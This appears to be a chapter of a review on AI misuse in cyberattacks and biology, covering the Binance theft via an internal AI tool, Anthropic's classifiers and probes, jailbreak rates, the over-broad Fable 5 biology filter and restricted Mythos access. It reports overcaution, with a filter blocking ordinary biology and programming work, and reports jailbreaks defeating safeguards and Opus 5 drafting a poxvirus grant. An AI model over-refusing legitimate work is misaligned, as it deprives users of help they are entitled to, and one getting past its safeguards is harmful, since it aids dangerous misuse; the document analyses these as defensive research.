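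According to Constantin, Binance's investigation found that the attackers had spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October they used one of those computers and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they emptied the exchange's wallets, the first five within four minutes.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed AI in general terms, telling Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagreed about this case, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the part played by the victim's AI was new. He said the other steps relied on old-fashioned deception, reused passwords and an employee permission that was too broad, and that "none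 of it required a model."

*Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) takes a position between the two. Roberts found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the theft, but thought the speed of the theft and of the money's movement through thousands of wallets suggested that the hackers were at least using AI to improve their methods. They may well have been, but speed is poor evidence of it, because an ordinary program can move money between thousands of wallets in minutes.

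Segal's account fits the published facts best. Zhao may be right about hacking in general, but doesn't identify anything that AI did for these attackers, and a company's founder has some reason to prefer an explanation outside the company. It is also unclear how much the internal tool mattered, since the attackers had already spent months inside employees' computers and might have reached the other two developers without it.

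The case reveals a weakness in safeguards that rely on identifying dangerous customers. Binance was a legitimate user of its own AI tool, but an attacker had taken over an employee's computer and was giving the tool instructions. The model's supplier could have vetted Binance thoroughly and still not prevented this. Limiting what the tool could reach would have been more useful.

### Theft, spying and disruption

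None of these operations was catastrophic in the sense of mass casualties or damage on a national scale. The Binance theft came to about 6% of the $100 billion in losses that Saeri and colleagues used as a threshold. By 3 November, other companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion of the stolen money, according to Constantin, and Binance promised to cover all customer losses. Roberts reports that customers could again withdraw bitcoin and other major currencies within about two days. Investors' withdrawals from bitcoin funds reached their highest daily total since June, but this was less than 1% of the funds' holdings.

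Even a record theft did not cause a wider panic, which is mildly reassuring about finance. But Binance is a cryptocurrency exchange, and few people need it to buy food or receive their wages. An attack that stopped a country's banks from processing payments for a week could do much more damage without stealing anything.

The harm from spying is harder to measure in money. Stolen drone designs could lead to deaths in a war, and people can't replace an exposed political opinion or identity record as they would a bank card. These harms are serious but fairly gradual, and they leave essential services running. National damage is a concern because the same access might also let an attacker shut something down. One case offers some evidence of this. The Chinese-speaking group got into a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them.

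Of these cases, the closest to the power supply was the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates' break-in at an energy company. They claimed they could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes. Anthropic reports only the claim and describes no disruption. The Chinese-speaking group also targeted energy companies, but its most direct intrusions were against organisations inside China, and it mainly took information.

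The concern about **water** is inferred from weak defences. The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues identified small utilities, including municipal waterworks, as the weakest points. Anthropic expects that as attacks get cheaper, targets that used to offer too little reward will become worthwhile, and small utilities fit that description. One waterworks serves only a town or a district, however, so an attacker would have to disable many to cause national damage. Agents can work on many targets at once, which makes that somewhat easier to imagine, but an attacker who breaks into an office network is still far from controlling the equipment that treats the water.

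Hospitals and clinics face constant attacks, whether or not AI is involved. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on a free medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. The security company VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the system in seven countries. The first attacks came within a day of the publication of new flaws in November 2026, and more than 1,000 followed over the next 23 days. This shows how little time a clinic has to install a fix. The results don't show whether the attackers used AI or how many real clinics they got into.

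Anthropic's findings include no blackouts or poisoned water supplies, so the public case for fearing such attacks still depends heavily on extrapolation from theft and spying. But Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so someone may have attempted such an attack with AI without appearing in its findings.

### A hundred thousand flaws

AI has also led to a sharp rise in newly discovered software flaws, but the danger depends on how many of them attackers use. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches with AI.

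The discovery of flaws is largely good news, because an owner can't repair a flaw that nobody has found. The share of known flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reported a similar figure for flaws that AI had discovered. A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that, for the time being, AI was more helpful for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

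Even if the share of flaws that were exploited stayed at 1.4% in both years, their number would have risen from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026, because more flaws were recorded. Some of that increase may be an effect of counting. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, the number of records has grown partly because more organisations can now issue them. For this reason, the scoreboard does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones. If many of the additional records describe minor flaws that would once have gone unlisted, a steady 1.4% could hide a rise in the share of serious flaws that are exploited.

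The count of exploited flaws is also a minimum, since it includes only flaws used in attacks that somebody noticed. Baines found that none of the medical records flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, despite the attacks on VulnCheck's decoys.

The practical difficulty for defenders is choosing which flaws to repair first. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advises security teams to consider whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed and how serious its failure would be, rather than relying on severity scores alone. This is sensible advice for a company with a security team, but a small water utility may have nobody to carry it out.

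### A route to other weapons

Even the most damaging cyberattacks on whole societies would not come close to ending humanity, according to 80,000 Hours. This seems right, because people can rebuild computer systems and fall back on manual methods, although many might die in the meantime. That is a reason to rank cyberattacks below engineered pandemics, but they still deserve attention because an attack can be a national catastrophe.

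80,000 Hours worries more that hacking could help attackers obtain other weapons. The Russian-linked theft of drone technology is a modest real example, since it involved conventional weapons and a state that already had many of its own. Hacking into a nuclear arsenal would be far harder, and nothing in these cases suggests that current AI agents could do it.

Hackers might also try to obtain a more dangerous AI model. 80,000 Hours mentions that terrorists or rogue states could steal one and repurpose it. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, partly to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Anthropic does not report any attempt to copy the model's parameters, which would have been much worse because no provider could then have cut off the group's access. The attack still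 shows that safeguards on a powerful model achieve little if outsiders can get a version without them.

Money is the most concrete link between hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US agencies have repeatedly described stolen digital assets as a major source of funding for North Korea's weapons programmes. If the FBI is right that North Korea robbed Binance, the country may have gained as much as $3.45 billion, the part of the stolen funds that had not been frozen or intercepted by early November. North Korea was stealing cryptocurrency long before AI agents existed. If agents now make such thefts cheaper or more frequent, they could help fund a nuclear programme even if nobody asks a model about nuclear weapons.

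## Classifiers and monitoring on hosted models

Anthropic's filters had mixed results against the scientists the company banned in 2026. Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with new protections against biological weapons. In June 2026 it released a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and blocked it from answering almost any question about biology.

### The threshold that triggered the safeguards

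A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold then in force for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this threshold if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, in obtaining, producing or deploying such a weapon. Anthropic would then have to add defences against misuse and protect the model's parameters from theft.

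Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution and said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

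Some of the evidence came from a planning exercise described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and an unprotected Claude model. Biodefence experts scored the plans written with Claude much higher and found far fewer critical failures in them. But an earlier laboratory pilot with eight people had found no uplift, and the Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, later found no clear increase in the number of novices who finished. The safeguards may therefore have been unnecessary for Opus 4. Anthropic also wanted practice in running them before it was sure it needed them, which is a good reason to start early.

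Anthropic now uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic said in 2025 that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold, which gives some support to his doubt.

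The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework draws similar lines. A model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" capability if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, refers to the attacker's resources instead of training. A model reaches its threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Different companies could therefore classify a well-funded beginner or a poor expert differently.

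The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that all its members have published plans for reducing such risks. Under these plans, each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its model has reached it.

### From refusal to a ban

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, sorts current safeguards into five kinds: training data filtering, further model training, monitoring, access control, and pre-release tests that help developers choose the other safeguards. A user of a hosted model may encounter several of them in turn.

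The first safeguard is **refusal training**. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to give answers that people prefer, including refusals to help with weapons. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) classes this as safety training. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, it was the company's main barrier in the model itself before Opus 4. It works well enough on plain requests and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but some users find wordings that get an answer anyway, which developers call *jailbreaks*.

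Anthropic worries most about *universal* jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. The experts it consulted thought that a weapons project would need help over a long period, because the work is prone to failure and demands knowledge and skill. A jailbreak that extracts one fact is of little use to such a project. For the same reason, the company did not design the 2025 safeguards to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

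Classifiers check both the user's requests and the main model's answers, and can stop an answer partway through. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules describing which uses are prohibited, clearly acceptable, or in between. It then had a model generate artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and in September 2025 they still protected only the Opus 4 family.

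**Probes** are a cheaper kind of check on the model's internal activity. For each *token* (a word or part of a word), the main model calculates long lists of numbers, known as activations. A linear probe turns them into an estimate of the probability that the conversation is harmful:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations. The probe learned the list of weights w and the constant b from conversations already marked harmful or harmless. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The main model has to calculate x anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. One odd word could give a misleadingly high score, so researchers at Anthropic average the scores over a run of neighbouring tokens when they train the probe.

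**Slower monitoring programs** review conversations afterwards to find what the instant checks missed. They can be more thorough because no user is waiting, but they cannot stop an answer that has already been sent. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, has contractors watch public forums and black markets for them, and aims to strengthen its classifiers against a new one within days or weeks.

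Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* introduced a rule that the company would keep all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. This is still a serious loss of privacy for a hospital or a drug company. Thirty days may also be too short to catch a slow project. The bird flu researcher's exchanges with Claude lasted several weeks, and a laboratory programme can take years.

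**Bans** come last, and they achieve little by themselves, as when the chikungunya platform returned within days. Review matters partly because it can connect a new account to an old one, as it did in the poxvirus case.

### What the classifiers stop, and at what cost

The first system appeared in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86%, with refusal training alone, to 4.4%. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. The 86% figure shows how weak refusal training is against someone who knows how to get round it. It does not mean that Claude answered most harmful requests, since these attempts were designed to defeat its training.

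On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Because every conversation needs this extra computing, a company has a strong incentive to use them on as few models as possible.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to improve all three results. The old system judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. They replaced it with a classifier that reads the whole exchange, which was more accurate but used 50% more compute. To reduce the compute needed, they added a probe that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The probe can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse requests itself.

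| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses per 100,000 test queries | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary traffic blocked | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |

A weakness counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and one in 198,000 queries to the new one. At the old rate, they would have expected between three and four in the new system, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The new system is therefore probably safer, but the fourfold improvement in the table is uncertain.

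Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Participants in the company's reward programme had also found none for an intermediate version, but experts working outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. This is a good reason not to treat the final system's record as proof that it has no universal jailbreak.

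The reduction in computing is much better established. Using 1% more computing instead of almost 24% makes it practical to protect many more models. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports the same benefit from a second paper from January 2026, which also combined probes with classifiers.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less accurate, which offers some reassurance. Cunningham and colleagues tested Opus 4 on difficult science questions while using two of the jailbreaks that had defeated the older system. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter might therefore get unreliable answers, which matters a good deal for a novice who cannot spot the errors. The researchers warn that other jailbreaks would probably reduce accuracy less.

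The evidence on safeguards in general is less precise. *Preventing AI Misuse*, an earlier GovAI overview by Clifford, concluded that no method was wholly reliable. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that developers were combining safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring, and that the combination strengthens protection against misuse. This fits Anthropic's figures, in which classifiers stopped most of what refusal training missed. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model have been less successful. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* notes that many of these methods hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that even a method that worked would remove it for legitimate users too.

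Outside testing in 2026 found that protection was uneven across companies.

None of these figures directly measures how many real attackers a safeguard stops. Most of the testers were trying to win a reward, and a language model graded the answers they obtained. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have started to use test results to estimate the remaining risk. Such an estimate also has to include how many people attempt misuse and how many then move to another model, which are the hardest numbers to find.

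### Ten thousand alarms and ninety-five real ones

Even a very accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if what it is meant to detect is rare. As an invented example, suppose people have 10 million conversations about biology with a model, and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Invented figures, rounded | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
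|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 10,000 | 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Of about 10,100 flags, 95 are correct, which is less than 1%. Catching all 100 dangerous conversations would hardly change that share. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share to about 9%.

The classifier may still be well worth having. It stops 95% of the dangerous use and 0.1% of the legitimate use, so Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio is 950. By their test, blocking the flagged conversations is worthwhile if the total harm from misuse is more than about a thousandth of the total benefit. But that calculation assumes a false alarm only blocks one conversation. If the company banned or reported everyone it flagged, it would do so to about 105 legitimate users for each dangerous one.

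The false alarms would also fall mostly on people such as virologists, who use the vocabulary of the forbidden category every day. If 1% of the 10 million conversations are about virology and all the false alarms fall on them, the classifier blocks one harmless virology conversation in ten. A company could then report an excellent average rate of 0.1% while virologists found the model nearly unusable. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured may likewise understate the rate for biologists, because most of the traffic in their sample presumably had nothing to do with biology.

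Human reviewers could sort the flags, but at ten minutes each, 10,100 flags would take almost 1,700 hours. If the 10 million conversations represent one month's traffic, the company would need about a dozen full-time reviewers who know enough biology to understand what they read. More than 99 in every 100 conversations they opened would be harmless, so they could easily stop paying attention. A slower automatic check could screen the flags first. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, the reviewers would have about 190 conversations to read, nearly half of them dangerous. In practice it would probably do worse, since a conversation that misleads one classifier is likely to mislead the next.

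Looking at whole accounts helps in a similar way. Suppose a company investigates anyone with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If an ordinary user has a 0.1% chance of being flagged in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, only about one ordinary user in a million would be investigated. But if the chance is 10%, as for the virologists, nearly a third of them would be. Account review can therefore separate most customers from a possible attacker with little effort, but it does much less to separate an attacker from a professional who works on the same organisms. To tell those two apart, reviewers need the outside evidence that Koblentz described, such as a researcher's publications and funding.

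### The broad filter on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it no longer trusted the narrow filter, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the new generation predicted how genetic changes would affect shell assembly in a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. It outperformed specialised models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Better predictions could improve treatments, but Anthropic feared the same ability might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

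The company therefore extended the filter from a short list of weapons topics to most of biology and chemistry. When a request triggered the filter, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it, and told the user about the switch. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. Across all the topics it restricted, including hacking, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

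Biologists noticed the filter immediately, and The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) appeared the day after the launch. The anonymous biologist who complained about blocked health questions and coursework was describing the same filter.

Rob Patro's complaint is more telling because the blocked work was programming. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from sequencing data, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes preparing detailed instructions for the job, including how to test the result. Fable 5's safeguards immediately flagged the request and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already converted several other programs fairly smoothly with Opus models, and the new version of salmon was eventually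 completed. The filter kept him from using a better tool but didn't stop the project, and it is hard to see how it protected anyone.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the filter was too broad. It said it had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Its reason was that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology. This is a fair defence of a temporary measure, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the filter's breadth, since converting a gene-counting program, which the filter caught, has little to do with weapons.

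A filter that stops nearly all dangerous biology and nearly all harmless biology has a GovAI Targetedness Ratio close to 1, compared with 950 in the example above. It is worthwhile only if the harm from misuse would exceed the whole benefit of letting people use Fable 5 for biology. The fallback reduces both the benefit lost and the harm prevented, because scientists lose only the difference between the two models and a malicious user can still get whatever help the weaker model provides.

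That help may be considerable. Since August the fallback for biology has been Opus 5, which drafted the poxvirus grant application despite its own safeguards. Anthropic says, correctly, that Opus 5 has less biological ability than Fable 5 and could give a malicious user less help, but this is only partly reassuring.

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, a substantial improvement for most people. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Students and patients should now see far fewer fallbacks, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. The company says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how often the classifier misses such research.

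Professional biologists gained much less. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, still lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects that often trigger a fallback. It recommends against using the models for professional biology research or drug development. The checks also cover attached files and search results, so a paper can trigger a fallback even when the scientist's question doesn't.

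When the biology classifier blocks a request to Fable before the model has produced any output, Anthropic still charges the customer for it. The answer from Opus is charged separately, minus a credit for part of the extra processing. Anthropic says that charging for blocked requests discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives.

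That statement depends on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic uses the term for blocked content that its rules do not cover. Those rules cover a large share of dual-use biology, so blocking a vaccine researcher's question about a virus does not count as a false positive, even though the researcher loses an hour of work or gets a worse answer. Published error rates can therefore keep improving while the people with the most to gain from the model remain blocked.

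Anthropic defends the restriction with two examples of useful work that looks dangerous. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on a toxic component of snake venom. A classifier can learn that some requests are harmless, but it can't tell who is growing a pathogen, so Anthropic plans a separate access route for vetted scientists.

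## Claude Mythos and access for vetted users only

Anthropic tried vetting users in cybersecurity before it planned a separate route for biologists. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional hacking ability, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Only selected organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

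Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the decision. Within weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox flaws, it succeeded 181 times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

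The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October the programme became part of a three-tier verification scheme, and Anthropic put existing members in the top tier.

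Anthropic has also changed what it withholds. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now offers one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards and is on general release, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use. The public can therefore use the model only with safeguards, so the restriction is no stronger than those safeguards.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports on an open letter that called this period the "defenders' window". But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair and the organisations that run the software install it. In a hypothetical case where defenders find 80% of the flaws attackers would later use,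 repair half of those in time, and get 60% of the repairs installed, they would close only 24% of the flaws (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6).

### GPT-2 and the charge of marketing

Seven years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing passages of text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Two recent computer science graduates had already published their own copy in August.

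People now mostly remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, which is fair as a judgement of the danger, since much better text generators have been on general sale for years. But the nine-month delay did little harm, and the staged release let OpenAI look for abuse before releasing more.

InfoQ reports that online commenters soon compared Mythos to GPT-2, and that one suggested Anthropic might be withholding it partly because it was so expensive to run. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic also had investors to impress, since by September it and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

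In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) says he thinks the caution is justified, though he accepts that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. He traced the OpenBSD repair through public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who said that AI-written reports of flaws had recently gone from obviously wrong to good.

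Kroah-Hartman was talking about AI reports in general, which gives Schneier's claim some support. Other models may well have been nearly as good at finding flaws. Anthropic's Firefox comparison concerns a different skill, building attacks, and includes only Mythos and the company's own earlier model. So Schneier could be right about finding flaws, and Anthropic could still have had good reason to worry about attacks. The announcement was certainly useful publicity, but Anthropic could point to real flaws that maintainers then repaired, whereas OpenAI had only predicted harm from GPT-2.

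### What defenders fixed

Anthropic reports the flaws it finds in open-source software to its maintainers and tracks many of these flaws in a public ledger. The best-known critical count of the results comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed by 2 November and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

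Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found more fixes. Anthropic counts 629 flaws that maintainers have published a fix for, whether or not they replied to its report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the numbers for the earlier stages.

| Open-source flaws, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
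|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws the reviewers confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers published a repair | 629 |
| Flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger | 217 |

After seven months, maintainers had therefore repaired only about 12% of the reported flaws, or 4% by the narrower count. In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed 97 repairs for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while the number of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000.

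The table leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own products, and there could be many of them. The programmer pancake (2026) notes in *Myths in R2Land* that a single version of Firefox, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. That is more than the ledger's entire count of fixes. More than 100 developers had spent about two months on the work.

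Most open-source projects have far fewer people. pancake maintains radare2, a tool for analysing software, mostly alone and as a hobby. pancake asked Anthropic for a free scan and received 372 reports in one email. They were well written, and pancake found no false alarms among them. But the project's rules require it to fix and publish any known flaw within 24 hours, which one person could hardly do for 372 at once.

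Other maintainers have received much worse reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity. Anthropic's dashboard shows a success rate of 94%, but only for the candidates that outside reviewers had checked, about 17% of the total. The rate for the rest could be much lower. Anthropic's free scanning service also sends unreviewed reports to some projects that request them. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company does not have enough people to validate everything its models find.

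AI-written repairs have not solved the problem either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws, with the settings available to vetted security professionals. The models seldom removed a flaw completely without changing how the software behaved, and they often closed one route of attack but left another open. Both models are weaker than the best available now, so the result may be out of date. Still, it helps explain why repairs have lagged so far behind discoveries.

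VulnCheck also argues that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic implied, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws the company was credited with finding. But reporting flaws privately and repairing them early should also keep that number low, so it doesn't show whether the other flaws were harmless or defenders dealt with them in time.

Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and may gain from a dramatic story. VulnCheck's main conclusion is still sound for open-source software. When Anthropic (2026) launched a larger programme for defenders in October, the company admitted that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

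### A head start of about five months

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, but the first arrived sooner. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would initially get access to its strongest hacking abilities. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released the parameters of its GLM-5.3 model at about the same time. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

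The head start therefore lasted about five months from the public announcement, plus the few weeks before it when some partners were already using the model. On 8 September, near the end of that period, the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed. Even allowing for the repairs it leaves out, defenders spent much of the time finding flaws that they would have to fix later.

The head start was shorter than Anthropic predicted, but attackers may not have taken advantage at once. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is mildly reassuring, but the model had been available for little more than a month, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

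Defenders do have less time to deal with each flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different models increasingly find the same flaws. Anthropic used to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw's details. For new reports from January 2027, it will give them 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure. The change is reasonable if attackers would soon find the flaw anyway, but otherwise Anthropic will be telling them about a weakness that an overworked volunteer hasn't had time to fix.

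Small defenders gained least from the head start. The launch partners were mostly very large companies, and Anthropic's verification programme for other security professionals did not cover Mythos models until October, by which time anyone could download GLM-5.3. In August, however, Anthropic had already made Mythos 5's abilities available through partners' security products and created a $35 million fund to provide free use, partly for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

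Anthropic had good reason to begin with large organisations, because a fix to Linux or Firefox also protects a small clinic that runs it. But the clinic still has to install the fix, which is difficult on some equipment. InfoQ quotes a commenter who worried that hundreds of millions of hard-to-update devices will remain vulnerable more or less forever. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

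### How an applicant gets access

In October, Anthropic published the rules for its new tiers. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because testing whether a flaw is real looks much like an attack. Approved users face fewer blocks. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

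| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Investigating attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main checks | Identity and a description of the work | Evidence of expertise, background checks, stricter account security | The same, plus an in-depth review with the US government |
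| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

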